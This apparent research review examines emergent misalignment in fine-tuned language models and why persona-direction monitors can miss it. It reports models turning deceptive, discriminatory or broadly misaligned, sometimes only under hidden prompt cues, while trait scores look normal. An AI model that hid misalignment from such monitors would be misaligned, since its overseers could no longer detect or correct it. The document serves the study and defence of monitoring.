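A trait direction can pass the usual causal tests and still mislead a developer about a training run. The model may become misaligned without moving along the direction, or move along it without becoming misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report both cases in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, mainly from experiments that train the same model on the same data with two different methods.

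### One dataset, two training methods

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, once with rank-32 LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. They trained control models on secure answers to the same coding requests. Each model gave 800 answers to eight standard questions. The misalignment rate is the share of all 800 that were both coherent and misaligned. They extracted a persona direction, again as a difference of means, from the misaligned and aligned answers of LoRA models that had become misaligned.

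In a demanding causal test, Drake and Eberstadt extracted the direction from one model and added it to another that shared only pretraining with the first. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when they added random directions of the same length. For ablation, they needed a model with more misalignment to remove, so they used one fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Ablating that model's own persona direction cut its misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction made no difference.

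Over four runs of training the chat model on insecure code, the misalignment rate averaged 3.4% with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. In the run the researchers examined most closely, the shift in activations had a cosine of +0.11 with the persona direction under LoRA and −0.10 under full fine-tuning.

Yet after full fine-tuning, 19.5% of the model's coherent code was insecure across three runs, compared with 13.7% for the control. A developer tracking the persona direction would have seen the model move away from misalignment, whereas a security test of its code would have shown the harm. Tracking the direction assumes that harmful training moves activations along it, which was not true here. Full fine-tuning also moved the chat model against the direction when the training code was secure, so this movement reflects the training method more than the data.

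Even the sign of the movement depends on the text used to measure it. The cosines above were measured on the answers used to define the direction. On 200 answers that the original chat model wrote to other questions, the cosine was −0.04 for LoRA and −0.21 for full fine-tuning. By this measure, the LoRA model had moved slightly away from the persona even though it was misaligned. Its score was still higher than that of the model trained on secure code, so comparing it with a matched control would have revealed the misalignment.

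One of the five LoRA runs gave misaligned answers only 0.12% of the time, the same as its control, but its activations moved 6.6 units along the persona direction, close to the five-run average of 7.9. The refusal direction would have been no better a guide to misalignment. Under LoRA, training on insecure code moved the chat model 2.4 units down that direction and training on secure code moved it 5.3, so the harmless run would have looked worse.

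Another drawback of Drake and Eberstadt's persona direction for monitoring is that it can be extracted only from a model that is already misaligned. They therefore also used Chen and colleagues' method to build an evil vector from the original chat model, which is available before training. Adding this vector to the chat model produced misaligned answers 11.5% of the time, whereas adding their own direction at the same strength produced none. But ablating the evil vector from the medical model didn't reduce its misalignment, which was 21.0% before and 27.3% after, so this was not the vector that the misaligned model depended on.

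### Steering during training

In the same medical setting, Drake and Eberstadt also subtracted the persona direction during training, then switched the steering off before testing. Over three runs, the misalignment rate rose from 19.2% to 28.4%, though one might expect it to fall. Subtracting random directions lowered it to 12.0%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, subtracting the persona direction raised the rate from 24.2% to 49.7%.

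As a simplified example, suppose the training data favour a projection of 2 on the persona direction. If the experimenter steers by subtracting 4 throughout training, the weights must produce a projection of 6 to compensate. A developer who measured the projection with the steering on would read 2, as in an ordinary run, but would read 6 with the steering off. The score measured with the steering on would therefore no longer mean the same thing as it did at the original checkpoint.

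Adding the direction during training should have the opposite effect, because the weights then need to change less to produce it. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding an evil persona vector was very effective at preventing emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning, but that in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning its task.

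Drake and Eberstadt also added their persona direction during full fine-tuning on insecure code. Misalignment was 0.50%, the same as without steering. They take this as evidence that movement along one direction cannot create broad misalignment during training. But the compensation argument also predicts no increase, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found that training a model against a fixed probe's score can improve the score while the unwanted behaviour remains.

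### The persona as a shortcut

Drake and Eberstadt explain the difference between the methods by describing the persona as a shortcut. A low-rank update has little capacity to build a separate mechanism for writing insecure code, so it instead strengthens an existing malicious persona, which makes such code more likely but also affects everything else the model says. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the narrow skill directly, without the shortcut. They suggest that bad medical advice is so close to general misalignment that learning it has broad effects under either method. In the chat model, it produced misalignment rates of 25.1% with LoRA and 22.1% with full fine-tuning.

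Several results fit this account. As the LoRA rank rose from 1 to 64, misalignment fell from 10.4% to 1.3%. With full fine-tuning on insecure code, misalignment never exceeded 0.75% at any of eight checkpoints, so there was no sign of a persona appearing early and then disappearing. The researchers also measured the slope of the training loss along the persona direction. In the original chat model, the slope on insecure code was −0.52, so moving activations towards the persona lowered the loss. After full fine-tuning, the slope was about −0.004, so the same movement barely lowered it.

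They repeated the slope measurement on models fully fine-tuned on three kinds of bad advice. The table gives the size of each slope, a separate rating of how explicitly harmful the training answers were, and the average misalignment rate of the base and chat models.

| Training data | Explicit harm | Size of loss slope | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
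| Extreme sports | 66 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 53 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Unlike the harm ratings, the slopes put the datasets in the right order. But these slopes come from finished models, with one run per cell, so they don't show that a developer could forecast misalignment before training. The 7-billion-parameter model is a counterexample, because after training on medical advice it was misaligned about 24% of the time, although the slope was only 0.013. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that this smaller model became misaligned directly, without the shortcut. If the account allows that, a small slope cannot rule out misalignment.

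The account has other weaknesses. Secure code also had a slope of −0.37 in the original chat model, so most of the pull towards the persona was not specific to insecure code. The effect of rank also depends on the learning rate. At a lower rate, the rank-1 model learned nothing and showed no misalignment, while the rank-64 model reached 5.1% misalignment. The researchers' direct measure of the distance between a dataset and general misalignment barely separated medical advice from code.

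It is also unclear how far the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning extends beyond Qwen 2.5. Wang and colleagues found that training on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o, but they don't report whether the training updated all the weights. A developer therefore cannot assume that full fine-tuning on insecure code is safe in another model.

### Explanations that do not need a persona

Broad misalignment may be easier to learn than narrow misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that the general solution is more stable and efficient. An existing persona could still be the reason the general solution is efficient. Minegishi and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that harmful features overlap with the features being trained.

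Another explanation is that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by measuring movement along the axis from the base model to the chat model. All four of their fine-tuned chat models moved back towards the base model by nearly the same proportion, with cosines of about −0.75 to −0.80, yet only the LoRA model trained on insecure code became misaligned. Erosion measured this way can't explain the difference. But the axis may be too general to measure lost safety, because it reflects everything that post-training changed, including the chat format.

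Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*, trace the effect to the chat template, the fixed tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. The same opening tokens come before every question, so a bias that training attaches to them can spread to unrelated subjects. According to the project page, replacing a few of these tokens with close substitutes raised a misaligned Qwen 2.5 7B's alignment score from 39.7 to 73.2 on average, and to 92.1 in the best case. The team also restored alignment by replacing the attention data stored for the opening tokens with the original model's.

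These results are good evidence about where the misalignment enters, but the opening tokens could themselves carry a persona. The results also suggest that a monitor that reads plain text without the template might detect little movement, even along a good direction. A developer could check this by scoring the same prompts twice in the fine-tuned model, once normally and once with the original model's stored data for the opening tokens. The difference would measure how much of the score comes from the template.

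Harmful training might also weaken a model's ability to keep characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this possibility from a shift of the Assistant towards harmful characters. If evil and kind prompts came to produce similar activations, the evil direction would gradually lose its meaning. Tracking the distances between many role vectors would reveal this. The paper proposes preserving how each persona answers questionnaires during harmful training to test whether the Assistant still changes.

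### Changes in the assistant role

Tracking the evil vector can also miss a decline in the model's usual character. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas became stronger, while features for safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that helpful-assistant features decline in misaligned versions of GPT-4o.

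Early measurements in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models suggest that narrow fine-tuning moves the vectors for nearly all roles in a common direction. In misaligned models, the vectors for the assistant and the default role often move further than the rest. The common movement also appears in a fine-tuned control that stayed aligned, so it does not by itself indicate misalignment. Within each family, misalignment was higher in models where the assistant vector had separated more from the other role vectors, but each family had only three to five misaligned models. The role vectors also became more spread out, which is some evidence against a collapse of personas.

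A developer could separate the assistant's own movement from the movement it shares with other roles by subtracting the median shift of all roles from the assistant's shift. If the median shift were 3 units away from the original assistant and the assistant role moved 5, the assistant's own movement would be 2. A score for the assistant alone would combine its own movement with the shared movement.

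### More than one kind of misalignment

Fine-tuned models can be misaligned in different ways while having the same overall rate. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight models fine-tuned on each of 13 datasets. They excluded test questions from the same subject as the training data and expressed each change as a share of the possible increase:

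shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. If deception rises from 50% to 65%, for example, the shift is 0.15/0.50 = 0.30.

Misalignment rates on the eight standard questions correlated fairly well with the overall amount of change (rank correlation 0.84), but did not reflect some large changes in single behaviours. Averaged over the models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on these questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Fine-tuning on misaligned mathematics also gave a rate of 0.00 but shifted deception by 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical standard rates, the largest difference in any one behaviour was typically 0.28, and random variation in the test questions accounts for only about 0.07. Some shifts may reflect lost ability instead of a change in disposition, and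 each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

This weakens the premise that one direction can represent misalignment in general. It also affects monitors that track several directions, such as the seven-trait monitor, if they are calibrated against only one overall rate. An alarm for a model that had become more deceptive but scored zero on the standard questions would count as a false alarm. Detecting such changes requires separate behavioural tests, and a monitor would need to be calibrated against each of them.

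Persona directions also differ between training datasets. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from models trained on insecure code and on medical, financial and sports advice. After they corrected for the uneven spread of activations, the cosines between datasets were 0.03 to 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 between repeated runs on code. The correction reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04, so most of their apparent agreement came from the uneven spread.

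### Harmless data in the wrong context

Training on harmless data can also make a model misaligned. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on answers that were appropriate in their original context. One dataset recommended selecting farm animals by sex, and another recommended keeping and sharing research data. The models then applied the same advice to people's jobs and private information.

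The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on questions about gender equality, and from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on questions about privacy. It never exceeded 2% on the standard questions for emergent misalignment. Context confusion is therefore a separate cause of harmful behaviour and does not explain broad misalignment.

Bakman and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction for each of their three subjects, the third being physical safety. The directions were nearly orthogonal, so one that detects sexist advice would be little help in detecting privacy violations. They did not track a general evil vector, but the low rates on standard questions give little reason to expect that it would have moved much. Tracking a chosen set of directions may miss the trait that changes, even if each direction represents a real trait.

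Context confusion seems to occur because the training and test questions already have similar activations in the original model. Fine-tuning then shifted both in similar ways. Adding the training questions' average shift to the original model's activations on the test questions made it give more misaligned answers. The researchers also reduced the similarity during training by subtracting part of the test questions' average activation, which lowered misalignment in most cases. But this also impaired learning somewhat, which may account for part of the benefit. The training loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 in ordinary training.

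This mechanism suggests a more useful measurement than a general trait score. Before training, a developer could look for sensitive questions whose activations are close to those of the training data, then test the model's answers to them at each checkpoint. Li and colleagues found that distance from the training data also helps predict where harmful fine-tuning has the most effect. It is important to find out which subject is vulnerable because general safety examples did not reliably prevent the privacy failures, even when they outnumbered the original training examples four to one, but adding 50 good examples about privacy brought the failures down to the original model's level.

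### Changes that neutral prompts miss

Other changes appear only when the prompt contains a particular cue. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues further trained misaligned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on helpful, honest and harmless answers. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions but was still substantially misaligned when a system prompt mentioned coding. Other coding cues brought back some misalignment.

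Irrelevant cues can have the same effect. The LessWrong post *Flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* describes models trained on harmful data with unhelpful or nonsensical system prompts. When tested without those prompts, the models showed almost no misalignment outside the training subject, but with them they were as misaligned as models given ordinary harmful fine-tuning. Models trained with inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for the bad behaviour during training, did not have this hidden misalignment.

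Neutral prompts could miss such a change even if the persona direction represented the trait correctly. A developer could look for this by scoring the same questions with and without a suspected cue c, at the original checkpoint and at checkpoint k:

conditional change = [xₖ(with c) − xₖ(without c)] − [x₀(with c) − x₀(without c)]

Suppose a coding prompt raises the evil score by 0.2 before training and by 1.7 afterwards. The conditional change is 1.5, even if the score without the prompt has not changed. Subtracting the original 0.2 matters because a coding prompt may affect any model's activations.

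The developer still has to guess the cue. The obvious candidates are system prompts, answer formats and subjects from every earlier stage of training, including stages that later safety training was meant to correct. Neither the projections nor the behavioural tests would reveal a cue that nobody thinks to test.
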